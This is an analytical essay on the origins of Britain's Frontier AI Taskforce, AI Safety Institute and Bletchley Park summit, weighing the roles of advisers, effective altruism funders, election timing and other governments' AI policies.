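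At least three of those tests, on Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took place before release, according to TIME. Two of TIME's sources said the Gemini test found no significant new risks. The British institute had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, but TIME noted that it had not yet shown that its tests made any model safer. It often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them. The first year therefore showed that a government could hire such a team and get access to models, which many people had doubted, but it provided much less evidence about whether the public was safer as a result.

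### What was settled before he arrived

Much of what people associate with Hogarth was in place by 18 June 2023, including the funding, the reporting line, the plan for a summit and the companies' promise of access. Even the interest in evaluation predated his appointment. The AI Council had already proposed testing models, and officials wrote in the appointment announcement that access would help the Taskforce build better evaluations.

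Hogarth decided, or at least helped decide, what the Taskforce would test for. The AI Council had focused mostly on reliability, while his team concentrated on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. He told peers that "we have chosen to prioritise the national security risks", which suggests he had some choice. He also chose the staff and partners, many of them from organisations that specialised in severe risks, such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety.

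The September renaming is weaker evidence of his influence. Neither the ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament nor Hogarth's own report identifies who proposed it, and the work had already changed by then.

Under Hogarth's leadership, the plan to use AI in public services fell behind. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who gave evidence alongside him, had chaired a group for the technology department that collected ideas for the Taskforce. The ideas included helping the call centres that deal with the public, and none concerned defence. Lawrence asked why the security work was not in the Ministry of Defence. Hogarth said he had not abandoned the public services work and was only dealing with the most urgent risks first. He never got to it, because ministers left it with the department when they created the Institute in November.

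Hogarth had much less effect on regulation. In the *Financial Times* he had supported "significant regulation by governments". A year later, he wrote in his fourth progress report that one principle of British strategy was that premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation. He was describing the government's policy and may still have disagreed with it, but the policy had not moved towards his view.

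### Another chair

The April announcement gives some idea of who else might have led the Taskforce. The UK government published endorsements from Doug Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and from Marc Warner, chief executive of the AI company Faculty. Warner also sat on the AI Council, with Lawrence, Adrian Joseph of BT and Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind (UK government's *AI Council*). Any of them would have been a natural choice to lead a body meant to spread the use of AI, though there is no evidence that ministers approached them.

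A chair of that kind, appointed in April, would probably have begun with pilots in public services, for which there was plenty of demand. Tech Monitor reported in June that the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, hoped productivity gains from AI could pay for tax cuts, and that the health secretary wanted to use it in the NHS. Such a Taskforce might well have tested models for reliability, but it is hard to imagine it having a team testing whether they could help with biological weapons by November. The two kinds of chair still overlapped somewhat. Warner spoke in April of protecting national security, and Faculty later became one of Hogarth's partners.

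By June the realistic alternatives were different, because Sunak now wanted a safety research team before his summit. If Hogarth had declined, Sunak could have asked an academic, or Clifford, who had warned publicly that month about AI that people could not control. Either would have started with Rajkumar, the companies' promises and the November deadline, and would very likely have built a testing team of some sort. Hogarth's appointment probably made a large difference to who joined and how soon, but little to the Taskforce's purpose.

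An academic might have attracted researchers just as well but would have had less experience of building an organisation from nothing. Clifford had that experience, but chairing the Taskforce would have left him less time to negotiate with other governments that autumn, which might have weakened the summit. Any chair would have had to recruit from much the same places as Hogarth, because in 2023 very few people outside the AI companies and the AI safety community knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

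## Investigations of the advisers and their ties

Hogarth took up his post after Sunak had changed course, so the people who might have changed the prime minister's mind were those advising ministers earlier that spring. Journalists looked for them in September and October 2023. They found many ties between the Taskforce and the AI safety community, but mostly among people who joined the Taskforce after Sunak had announced the summit.

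The ties also varied in strength. Someone who had trained or worked on severe AI risks before joining the government belonged to the community, unlike someone who had only met its members or read their essays.

### Clifford, de Zoete and Rajkumar

Clifford was already advising the government on foundation models by 24 March 2023, when Warnock (2023) published extracts from an interview with him in *UK government should have intervened in DeepMind, says EF's Matt Clifford*. Ministers had asked him which AI capabilities the state should own "rather than just access". He talked about a language model for the public sector and a national supply of computing power, so they had evidently not hired him to advise on extinction risk. But he also suggested that the government might fund alignment research, which he thought the market neglected, partly to make models reliable enough for public services.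 That argument could easily have led ministers from their first plan to safety research, though there is no record of Clifford making it to Sunak.

TIME described Clifford in 2024 as being on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI companies. He was modest about his part in the summit when he spoke to ChinaTalk, a podcast about technology and China, a few months after it. He had worked on it for ten weeks, and he attributed much of what happened in 2023 to Sunak's belief that there was little time to act. He also recalled that the risks people in China wanted to discuss were much like those in a post on an effective altruism forum. He said he didn't know enough about the history to tell whether one list had influenced the other. Clifford knew the community's ideas well, but he had made his career in start-ups and wasn't a member.

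De Zoete had even weaker ties. His Oxford biography lists a job as an adviser in the education department from 2010 to 2013, a start-up, and a seat on the Cabinet Office's board from 2020, but no work on AI before he advised Sunak. He joined an AI governance centre at Oxford after leaving Downing Street, and the Institute, now abbreviated to AISI, lists him as its director. These later posts could make him look like a long-standing member of the field. His biographies do not give the month in 2023 when he began advising Sunak, so it is unclear whether he was there when Sunak decided to hold a summit.

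Rajkumar was a member. His page at a Cambridge machine learning laboratory names David Krueger, who works on alignment, as one of his two doctoral supervisors, and mentions an interest in policy for "the responsible development of AGI". The rest of the page describes fairly ordinary research on how deep learning works, funded by a Twitter scholarship. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, Donelan recruited him herself, and he paused his doctorate to join her department in April 2023. How she found him is not publicly known.

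Rajkumar's starting date is uncertain. When he left in August 2024, he wrote that he had spent two years creating the Institute, the summit and a national computing resource for researchers. UKTN reported that he had advised the technology department and its predecessor for two years, which would mean he started before ChatGPT came out. He may have had an earlier part-time role, or been rounding up. If he was there in 2022, ministers already had a frontier AI researcher in the department when they published their relaxed white paper, and his presence alone did not change their minds.

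### Phillips and the Blair–Hague report

Warnings had reached Downing Street before any of these three advised Sunak. James Phillips, a scientist, became a special adviser to Boris Johnson, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Invert the order*. He was one of the "weirdos and misfits" recruited by Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser. Just before the summit, Phillips (2023) recalled in *Mind games* that his team had often spoken to researchers at AI companies. He said some of them were frightened of what they were building and thought superintelligence was much closer than public discussion suggested.

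Phillips did not date these conversations, and he wrote about them after the subject had become fashionable. But Cummings left Downing Street in November 2020, so some of them probably took place well before ChatGPT. If so, alarmed researchers were already speaking by phone to advisers in Johnson's Downing Street who took them seriously. Yet it called no summit and founded no testing body. The episode is good evidence that access to Downing Street was not enough, even though Covid and Brexit are an obvious explanation for the inaction.

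Phillips had left government by June 2023, when Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, published *A New National Purpose*, a report on which he was a lead author. Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023) proposed a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, to test and control the most capable AI models. They also wanted the head of the Taskforce to report directly to the prime minister, and thought the Taskforce's £100 million was too little, at less than a tenth of DeepMind's annual budget. They recommended talking to every country, including China, about a loose set of founding principles.

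Much of this resembles what Britain did by November. But Sunak had committed to a summit before the report came out, and the Taskforce had reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary since April. The resemblance may mean only that Phillips and his colleagues knew which way the government was moving, or that they had been making the same case in private.

The government also left out the most ambitious part. Sentinel was meant to become the "brain" of a British regulator and eventually an international one, and companies might have had to submit their models to it by law. The Institute got no such powers. The report shows that by mid-2023 senior figures from both main parties were calling for a state laboratory to test AI, so the idea could have survived without Sunak.

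### Think tanks and their main funder

The *Annual Report 2023* of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) describes its staff as "exceptionally well-positioned" to contribute to the summit and the Institute. They wrote memos for policymakers and went on secondment to the technology department. GovAI also trained 24 newcomers through its three-month fellowships in 2023, twice as many as the year before. Some former fellows went to work at the Institute.

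All this is firm evidence of access but much weaker evidence of influence, because the report does not say what the memos recommended or whether ministers followed them. An earlier secondment shows that access can bring little influence. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's head of policy, had previously worked in the Cabinet Office, advising on Britain's approach to regulating AI, according to *Markus Anderljung*, a biography published by CNAS, an American think tank. In March 2023 that approach still treated rules for foundation models as premature.

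The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also clearly belonged to the community, and its staff had been pressing ministers on extreme risks. In the notice for its *2023 Annual Report* (2024), the Centre called 2023 a pivotal year and praised Britain's lead in AI safety, but it did not claim to have caused either the summit or the Institute.

GovAI's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In a 2024 review of its work, Open Philanthropy said its grantees had "contributed" to the summit. Its chief executive thought that without its years of funding, fewer experts would have been able to help and policymakers would have been "slower to act". Open Philanthropy has an interest in believing this, but it is more plausible that its funding sped up policymakers than that it caused the summit.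 He also admitted that the sudden public interest in AI had surprised the foundation.

### What the journalists found

Politico published a critical story in September 2023 about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's AI plans. The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit that works on data and democracy, published an investigation of the Taskforce in October. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* summarised its findings.

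The investigators went through public information about jobs, grants and investments. In its longer briefing, The Citizens reported these ties:

- Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021. He had also advised Open Philanthropy, and was living with its executive director, when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.
- David Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism, in five grants, and had mentored people for 80,000 Hours, a careers service in the movement.
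- Yoshua Bengio's institute, Mila, had received several million dollars from Google.
- Clifford's firm, Entrepreneur First, counted two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, among its investors.

Some of these concerns deserved an answer. Christiano sat on the Taskforce's advisory board while the government was working with the Alignment Research Center, which he had co-founded. That was a clear conflict of interest, whether or not it affected any decision. The department did not reply when The Citizens asked how the usual conflict-of-interest rules applied to the Taskforce in practice.

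The investigators were less convincing about the advisers' influence. Three of the four people they profiled, Christiano, Krueger and Bengio, appear in the Taskforce's report of 7 September, three months after Sunak announced the summit. Clifford was involved early enough to have had influence, but his documented ties were to DeepMind's founders, not to effective altruism. They did not mention Rajkumar, who had been in the department since April and whose supervisor was one of the people they profiled.

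| Person | First known role on AI under Sunak | Tie to the AI safety community |
|---|---|---|
| Clifford | Adviser, by 24 March 2023 | Acquaintance |
| Rajkumar | Department's policy adviser, by April 2023 | Member |
| De Zoete | Downing Street adviser, 2023 (month unclear) | None known before the post |
| Christiano | Advisory board, by September 2023 | Member |
| Krueger | Researcher, by September 2023 | Member |
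| Bengio | Advisory board, by September 2023 | Ally from mainstream AI research |

The Citizens covered only three of the board's seven members, leaving out the three security officials and the family doctor, which made the board look more one-sided than it was. Its briefing also reversed the terms of the agreement with the AI companies, describing them as receiving early access to models when they had promised to give it.

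Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" the money, but academic grants of that size usually pay for students, staff and computing.

A more basic problem is that the investigators had nothing to compare their findings with. Open Philanthropy had funded research on severe AI risks since 2015, when few others did, so anyone hiring experts in that field would have hired many of its grantees, whether choosing on merit or favouring friends. To tell the difference, an investigator would need to show that the Taskforce had passed over equally qualified people without such ties. The Taskforce did look outside that field at least once, since Heidy Khlaaf, whose background was in safety-critical software, led one of its first partnerships.

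The same method would also have revealed a network around Cummings. Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which was Cummings's idea. Phillips worked for Cummings in Downing Street, and de Zoete worked for Vote Leave, the campaign Cummings directed. On paper, Cummings connects the three at least as well as effective altruism does. These ties are not enough to conclude that Cummings was behind the summit, and the links to effective altruism need the same caution.

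### Replies from inside the movement

Open Philanthropy welcomed hard questions about its influence and said it wanted more funders to enter the field. It pointed out that its grantees disagreed deeply about how likely catastrophe was and how to prevent it. That answers the charge that it funded only one opinion, but not the charge that its funding made catastrophe the subject of debate.

Other supporters were happy to claim the influence. The American blogger Scott Alexander listed helping the British government create the Taskforce among the movement's achievements in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*. He gave no source for that item, though he had footnotes for many others. He counted anything that effective altruists had paid for or worked on, a much easier test to meet than whether it would have happened without them.

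Alexander also cited Politico's charge that effective altruists were "largely dominating the UK’s efforts to regulate advanced AI" as proof of the movement's success. The two accounts are not independent evidence, because Alexander, a supporter, was repeating Politico, a critic, and each had a reason to make the movement sound powerful.

"Dominating" was an exaggeration in any case. Britain made no binding rules for advanced AI, although Hogarth and Phillips had both publicly asked for them. The word fits the Taskforce's technical work better, since three of the Taskforce's first six partners came from the AI safety community. But its head of safety, Nate Burnikell, had previously worked on supply chains, Covid and housing for Ukrainian refugees, according to his government biography.

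### The advisers who lost their places

Some people with other priorities lost influence in 2023. That September the government closed the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which it had founded in 2018 to advise on the responsible use of data and AI. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that ministers made no public announcement. The eight members had been concerned with how public bodies were already using algorithms, for example to predict welfare fraud.

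Neil Lawrence, the board's interim chair, said nobody had discussed the closure with him beforehand and that he had "strong suspicions" about it. Another member contrasted the Taskforce's interest in national security with the board's attention to tools already in use. The department replied that the appointments were fixed-term and that it would now consult a wider pool of experts.

The older body had been in decline for years before Rajkumar or Hogarth arrived, although the timing looks damning because the Taskforce announced its own board in the same month. A former senior official told The Record that after four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state, the government no longer knew what the body was for. Its founders had expected it to become independent, but the department absorbed it. Ministers had also done little to make public bodies follow its standard for disclosing the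 algorithms they used. Frontier AI may still have brought about its end.

The closure changed how outsiders could advise the government. The old board's members were appointed through the standard public appointments process and kept minutes, while officials could consult the new pool one expert at a time, whenever they liked. Macon-Cooney and colleagues had urged ministers that summer to go further in the same direction, by dissolving the AI Council and giving more weight to the leading technology companies. They argued, fairly, that the existing advisers had missed the rise of large language models, but replacing those advisers made it easier for a small group to have influence.

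### Capture, preparation or chance

*Capture* usually means that a public body comes to serve the interests it is supposed to oversee. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) makes the charge most bluntly: "The weirdos have captured Westminster." It argues that billionaires' money made fringe ideas respectable and that politicians adopted them. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the civil society group AlgorithmWatch, makes a more careful criticism that is not specifically about Britain. It takes long-term risks seriously but argues that effective altruism and related schools of thought get outsized resources because their ideas suit Silicon Valley.

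If the network had captured the government, it should have won where ministers disagreed with it, but it did not win on regulation. It did better on the summit's subject and on what the Taskforce tested for, but by then Sunak wanted those things too. The money also doesn't explain the two best-placed advisers, Clifford and de Zoete, who had made their careers in business and politics. Capture is more persuasive as an explanation of whose fears took priority once the work had begun.

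The AI companies are a more plausible source of influence than the philanthropists. The New Statesman (2026) reported that Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, and that he addressed Keir Starmer's cabinet in November 2024. With such access to prime ministers of both parties, he did not need effective altruists to introduce him. The companies also remained free from regulation. Phillips complained before the summit that they preferred to have their models examined by partners they had chosen. ARC Evals had been such a partner before it worked with the Taskforce. But ministers had already preferred light regulation, so the companies may have got only what they would have got anyway.

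The case for preparation is stronger. A government could not borrow tests for dangerous abilities until somebody had developed them, and ARC Evals had done so. GovAI had trained people whom the department and later the Institute could use. Open Philanthropy's surprise at the events of 2023 suggests that these people did not know when ministers would become interested. They had prepared for a policy window but could not open one themselves, much as Phillips's contacts had failed to open one in Johnson's time.

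Preparation explains the speed and content of the work after June much better than it explains Sunak's decision in May. Company executives were warning him about AI by then, and there is no public evidence that a memo or a secondment changed his mind.

Chance affected who became an adviser. Donelan might have recruited a student with no interest in severe risks, and Rajkumar might have preferred to finish his doctorate. This matters less if someone similar would have taken his place. GovAI was offering staff to the department, so a replacement was probably available, though few outsiders would have had the secretary of state's trust from the start. Clifford and de Zoete would have been harder to replace with people from the AI safety community, because much of their value came from knowing business and Whitehall.

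Clifford acknowledged to ChinaTalk that he had been "playing on easy mode", and said that more talented people he knew had come away from government profoundly disillusioned. Several people like Clifford might have achieved a good deal with the same support from Sunak, and he might have achieved little without it.

### Whether several advisers made the outcome safer

A policy depends less on any one adviser if others could also persuade the prime minister to adopt it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three advisers each have an independent 40% chance of persuading a prime minister to act. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. But if they all make the same argument, a prime minister who is unmoved by one will probably be unmoved by the others, and the chance could be close to 40%.

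If each adviser has a different job and all the jobs are necessary, a larger team is more fragile. If three people each have a 90% chance of doing their part, all three will succeed about 73% of the time. With a fourth, the figure falls to 66%.

Only some of the work in 2023 depended on a single person. Many people were warning Sunak about AI, so losing one adviser would probably not have left him unaware of the danger. Clifford shared the summit negotiations with Jonathan Black. But in June 2023 Rajkumar was the only frontier AI researcher in a department of about 1,500 people. If he had left that spring, nobody in the department could have told officials which tests were possible, at least until Hogarth began hiring.

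The advisers could not determine what other countries wanted. Clifford thought China had been willing to talk in late 2023 partly because it felt far behind in AI, and he was not sure it would have signed even the declaration six months later.

The advisers' roles also depended on politics to different degrees. Clifford had chaired a public research agency since before Sunak took office, and by late 2024 he was drawing up an AI plan for the new Labour government. De Zoete had sat on the Cabinet Office's board under three Conservative prime ministers, so any of them could have asked for his help. His job as AI adviser ended in July 2024, the month Sunak lost the general election.

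## The political calendar and the approaching election

The advisers could work on AI in Downing Street only while a prime minister wanted them there, and in 2022 Britain had three prime ministers within two months. Boris Johnson announced on 7 July that he would resign, after a string of scandals. Liz Truss replaced him on 6 September and served for 49 days. Sunak took office on 25 October, five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

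Sunak took office five weeks before ChatGPT's release, but this coincidence mattered less than the luck of his becoming prime minister at all. He committed to a summit in late May 2023, seven months into the job. If ChatGPT and the developments that followed had come six months earlier, he would already have been in office when the decision arose.

### Johnson, Truss and Sunak

Truss beat Sunak among Conservative Party members by 81,326 votes to 60,399. If about 10,500 of her supporters had voted for him instead, he would have become prime minister seven weeks sooner, with little effect on AI policy. Truss's collapse mattered much more. She and her chancellor announced large tax cuts funded by borrowing, which unsettled the financial markets, and her government soon reversed most of the cuts. Prime ministers very rarely fall that fast, so nobody planning for AI could have counted on it.

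Once Truss had gone, Sunak was the obvious successor. He had come first in the MPs' final ballot that summer, and nobody stood against him in October after Johnson decided against a comeback. The most realistic alternatives to Sunak in 2023 are therefore Johnson, if he had stayed in office or returned, and Truss, if she had kept her job. What either would have done is speculation, but both left some evidence.

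In *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*, Johnson (2019) had already proposed something similar. He invited the world's governments to a summit on emerging technology in London the following year, but the pandemic dominated that year. He wanted "the broadest possible coalition" to agree on global principles. Most of the speech is about surveillance, censorship and algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage or what medicine a patient receives. The line people remember, about killer robots, is one of several jokes, along with those about limbless chickens and tiny robots that replicate inside human cells. Johnson rejected "anti-scientific pessimism" and called himself profoundly optimistic.

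A Johnson government might well have held a summit in 2023, since he liked the idea and liked hosting. He had also set up the vaccine taskforce on which ministers modelled the AI one. But his subject in 2019 was freedom against "digital authoritarianism", and China would have found it hard to sign a declaration about that. In The Independent's later interview, *Boris Johnson admits ‘love’ for AI and ChatGPT*, he is enthusiastic about using AI to cut the cost of government and railways, which is closer to the Taskforce's original purpose in April 2023 than to testing for biological weapons. That interview came two years after Bletchley Park, when many politicians had moved on to talking about savings, so it is weak evidence of what he would have thought in 2023.

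A week before the summit opened, Truss wrote to Sunak that she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation to China and asked him to withdraw it, according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. She argued that no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything it agreed. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) adds that she stressed the need to work with allies. She was writing as a backbencher and a defeated rival, without the pressure from officials and foreign governments that might have softened her position in office. Even so, if she had held a summit, she would probably have invited only allies. She never set out a policy on regulating AI in her seven weeks as prime minister, so it is unclear whether she would have held one at all.

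If these guesses are roughly right, Sunak mattered less to Britain's wish to host the summit than to the choice of severe risks as its subject or to China's presence.

### Far behind in the polls

The law required a general election by 28 January 2025, and the prime minister could call one sooner. The Conservatives were already far behind in the polls when Sunak became prime minister. Two weeks later, and three weeks before ChatGPT's release, a YouGov poll put Labour on 48% and the Conservatives on 25%.

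The polls barely moved during Sunak's first year as prime minister. An Ipsos poll that began a week after he announced the summit had Labour on 47% and the Conservatives on 25%, and found 80% of people dissatisfied with how the government was running the country (*Eight in ten Britons are dissatisfied*, Ipsos, 2023). Other polls that June put Labour 11 to 25 points ahead. In November, the month of the summit, Ipsos had Labour on 46% and the Conservatives still on 25%.

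Most of the public also expected Sunak to lose. In an Ipsos poll that finished on 16 May 2023, eight days before he met the AI executives, 63% of people expected Labour to be the largest party after the next election and 25% expected the Conservatives to be (London Loves Business, 2023). Only 20% foresaw the outright majority that Labour won. Anyone designing a new institute that spring had good reason to think it would soon answer to another party.

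### Votes, legacy and a good story

Many observers thought the approaching election explained the summit. A week before the summit, Gill (2023) suggested in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, might see AI as his best chance of a lasting legacy and a welcome distraction from problems at home. Gill thought this could explain why Sunak was rushing into an international summit before Britain had settled its own rules. Self (2023), the editor of Politics.co.uk, made a similar case in *After the AI summit, Rishi Sunak has a potential legacy to cite*. He compared Sunak with Theresa May, who committed Britain to net zero carbon emissions after the chaos of her Brexit years, partly, he thought, to secure her place in history. If the summits continued for years, as the United Nations climate conferences have, Sunak could claim to have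 started them.

Gill also gave the best reason to doubt that Sunak was after votes, which is that the summit was unlikely to win many. Self too wondered whether technology policy would matter in an election campaign. The Conservatives' identical scores in June and November support their doubts, though losses for other reasons could have hidden a small gain.

Sunak also passed up the more popular position on AI when he promised not to rush into legislation. In the New Statesman article *Voters don’t share Rishi Sunak’s easy-going approach to AI*, Hayward (2023) argued that Labour's preference for regulation better suited the public's caution. He cited a Survation poll in which 71% of people wanted technology companies to put quality and safety first, even if that took longer, and 12% wanted rapid innovation even at some risk. But he expected the cost of living and the economy to dominate politics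 in the coming year.

The summit gave Sunak a good story for a few days. Gill noted afterwards that prime-time news had featured driverless cars and possible cures for cancer instead of people losing their livelihoods to machines. He thought Sunak would count this as a clear win, but doubted that voters would notice. In The Independent's *Sunak risked looking like a doofus*, a columnist judged the summit a success and was struck by how little credit Sunak got. Some of the coverage was mocking, because Sunak ended the event by interviewing Elon Musk with what Gill called odd deference.

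The hope of winning votes explains very little. The wish for a legacy explains more, but mainly why Sunak hurried. A leader who expected to leave office soon could not let the G7 go first and hold a British summit in 2024 or 2025, as one expecting another five years could have. The wish for a legacy does not explain why Sunak chose AI, since he could have looked for one in almost any field, as May had. He may still have been sincere, because people often want to be remembered for something they believe in, and Gill thought he should be taken at his word that the subject mattered.

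His weak position could also have put guests off. Before the summit, Gill doubted whether a prime minister near the end of his term had the stature to convene such a meeting. Afterwards he wrote that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's ambition to lead, and that British influence might already have peaked. Foreign governments risked very little by attending. The AI companies had more at stake, and they could see from the polls that Labour, which wanted binding rules, would probably be in power soon. That may have made them keener on a voluntary scheme with Sunak, which could show the next government that laws were unnecessary, but no executive is on record giving this reason.

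### What Labour wanted in 2023

Labour had called for tougher rules before Sunak announced the summit. In the first week of June, Lucy Powell, the shadow culture secretary, proposed that developers should need a licence to work on advanced AI. Fox News reported her concern that nobody regulated how companies built, managed or controlled large language models. She suggested treating the technology like medicines or nuclear power, with licences from a public body at arm's length from ministers.

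Labour's policy looked new and thin. The Spectator's *Labour’s AI attack strategy comes unstuck* (2023) is a hostile account of a radio interview Powell gave that week, in which the presenter pressed her on her party's own record on AI. It argues that the opposition should offer more than a promise to do better. Later that month Keir Starmer, Labour's leader, spoke at London Tech Week, where Sunak had just promised more money for AI safety than any other government. Starmer focused on inequality, and asked whether AI could help build a society that left nobody behind.

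By the autumn Labour had a more specific proposal, to require companies to report to a regulator before training any model above a certain level of capability. Hayward thought the details remained unclear. Peter Kyle, who became shadow technology secretary in September, responded to the Bletchley Declaration by promising to introduce binding requirements urgently. He mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" for warning of grave dangers while declining to legislate. Kyle's colleague Alex Davies-Jones complained to PoliticsHome that the government had kept Labour "in the dark" about its plans for the summit.

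These politicians disagreed with Sunak about whether AI rules should have legal force, but none argued against holding a summit or testing models. Labour's June 2023 licensing plan could also have led to a testing team, probably inside a regulator, because a licensing body would have needed people able to examine models. There is much less evidence that Labour would have thought of holding an international summit at Bletchley Park, though opposition parties do not host summits and so have little reason to plan them.

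### The Seoul summit and the election

The follow-up meeting promised at Bletchley Park took place on 21 and 22 May 2024. According to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea would chair a virtual leaders' session on the first day, and Michelle Donelan would co-host a meeting of ministers in Seoul on the second. The agenda had widened from safety to include innovation and inclusivity.

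The Seoul summit produced more specific promises than Bletchley Park had. Ritchie and colleagues regard the companies' voluntary commitments as the most significant result. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI were among those that agreed to write safety frameworks, which are rules for keeping the risks of their most capable models tolerable. Governments agreed to build a network of safety institutes, and Yoshua Bengio's team released the first version of its scientific report. The Chinese government, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign the Seoul declaration.

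In a UK government statement, Sunak said many countries had followed Britain in founding AI safety institutes. In another government release, Donelan announced "Phase Two" of the safety agenda and called Bletchley a summit "which I spearheaded". She had been on maternity leave when Sunak announced the summit.

On the second day of the Seoul summit, Sunak called a general election for 4 July. His party was about 20 points behind in the polls, and he could legally have waited another seven months. Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown* noted that the election announcement had overshadowed the summit. Parliament dissolved on 30 May. If the summit had been held two weeks later, British ministers would have been co-hosting it during a campaign they were widely expected to lose. Sunak was partly responsible for the overlap, since he chose the election date, and he evidently did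 not think the AI agenda justified a delay.

Sunak lost the general election eight months after the Bletchley Park summit. He had called the election 575 days after taking office. The Downing Street meeting took place 211 days into that period, the summit ended 162 days later, and another 202 days passed before he called the election. The sequence from meeting to summit could therefore have happened about six months earlier or later and still have fallen within his time in office.

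That is more slack than the story of the five weeks implies, but little compared with the period in which a breakthrough in AI might have come. Suppose, for illustration, that the Downing Street meeting was equally likely on any day between the December 2019 election and the last possible date for the next one. On about 22% of those days, Sunak would have been in office with enough time left to hold the summit. The real chance could have been well above or below that, because AI advances do not come at random times and a different prime minister might also have acted.

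### If ChatGPT had come a year later

A one-year delay would have left no time to spare before the election. The table shows the events of 2022 and 2023 a year later than they happened, with the election date unchanged.

| Event | Actual date | A year later | What was happening then |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT released | 30 November 2022 | 30 November 2023 | Sunak in office |
| Taskforce funded | 24 April 2023 | 24 April 2024 | Four weeks before Sunak called the election |
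| Executives in Downing Street | 24 May 2023 | 24 May 2024 | Two days after he called it |
| Summit announced | 7 June 2023 | 7 June 2024 | Four weeks before polling day |
| Hogarth appointed | 18 June 2023 | 18 June 2024 | Election campaign |
| Summit opened | 1 November 2023 | 1 November 2024 | Starmer in office for four months |

On this timetable, Britain would probably not have held the summit. Sunak would have had no time to hold it, and Starmer would have had to take up the idea within weeks of entering office. November 2024 was also a bad date for the Americans, because Kamala Harris, who represented them at Bletchley Park, was running for president and had four days of campaigning left. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit, argued in a piece for the Blavatnik School of Government that the alternative to Bletchley was no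 summit, because Britain had not bid against other countries to host it, as happens with the Olympics. He was defending the event against critics who wanted a better one, and he did not examine whether another government might have held one later.

The summit's subject might also have changed. A Labour summit could have dealt with jobs and inequality, as Starmer did in his speech, or with common rules for companies. The extinction statement would have appeared during an election campaign, where it might have forced both parties to respond or been overlooked amid arguments over tax.

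A testing body would have been more likely to survive. Labour's licensing plan needed one, and officials would have had the Taskforce's £100 million, although Sunak would not yet have redirected it to safety. Recruitment might have been slower and harder, but the body might have had the legal powers that the Institute lacked.

Sunak believed that the AI companies cooperated largely because he passed no new laws. A government that threatened to license them might have been given less voluntary access to unreleased models, or it might have gained more if Parliament had passed a law requiring access.

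Holding back ChatGPT alone would not have delayed the more powerful GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished by the summer of 2022. If GPT-4 had still come out in March 2023, the alarm might have arrived on time or a few months late, leaving Sunak ample time before the election. Everything would have been delayed by a year only if several companies had been a year behind, which is a much bigger change to history than postponing one product.

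### If the election had come a year earlier

An election on 4 July 2023 would have left the same seven months between ChatGPT and polling day. The outcomes would have been much the same as in the first scenario, with some differences. Sunak would have been campaigning on the day he actually met the executives. A new Labour government would have inherited a Taskforce with money but no chair or safety mission, and Labour's own AI policy would have been a month old. But Starmer could have held a summit in the spring of 2024 without competing with an American presidential election.

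That election is hard to imagine, because a prime minister 20 points behind in the polls would not choose to call one a year and a half early. If the Conservatives had been popular enough to risk it, they would probably have won, and Sunak would have gone to Bletchley Park with more authority and less reason to hurry.

An early election is more believable in late 2022, if the Conservatives had been unable to agree on a successor to Truss. On YouGov's figures from that November, Labour would have won easily. Starmer would then have taken office at about the time ChatGPT came out, with up to five years until the next election. He could have studied the technology for a year, consulted on Powell's licences and let somebody else hold the first summit.

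## Other governments facing the same events

Without Sunak, the first summit would have needed another leader who wanted it. Other governments saw GPT-4 come out in March 2023 and heard the same warnings that spring, but they had none of his advisers. Their responses are a rough guide to what Britain might have done with different people in government. This comparison uses the first of Fearon's two methods, which is to find real cases that lack the supposed cause.

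The comparison is much less useful for judging how much the AI safety community mattered, because that community was active in the United States too. American non-profits organised both public appeals in spring 2023. Paul Christiano, who sat on the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023, was head of safety at the American institute by summer 2024.

### Promises and an order in Washington

The White House met the heads of AI companies about three weeks before Sunak did. On 21 July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary promises to President Biden, reproduced in the AI policy archive AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their models before release for dangers such as biological threats and cyberattacks, partly with the help of independent experts, and to share information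 about risks with governments. They did not offer government researchers access to unreleased models. Eight more companies joined in September.

Biden's executive order followed on 30 October. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines a class of large models that could help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. Hogarth's team was focusing on much the same dangers. Developers had to report safety tests to the government for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The leading models then on sale had used about a tenth of that, so the rule applied only to future models.

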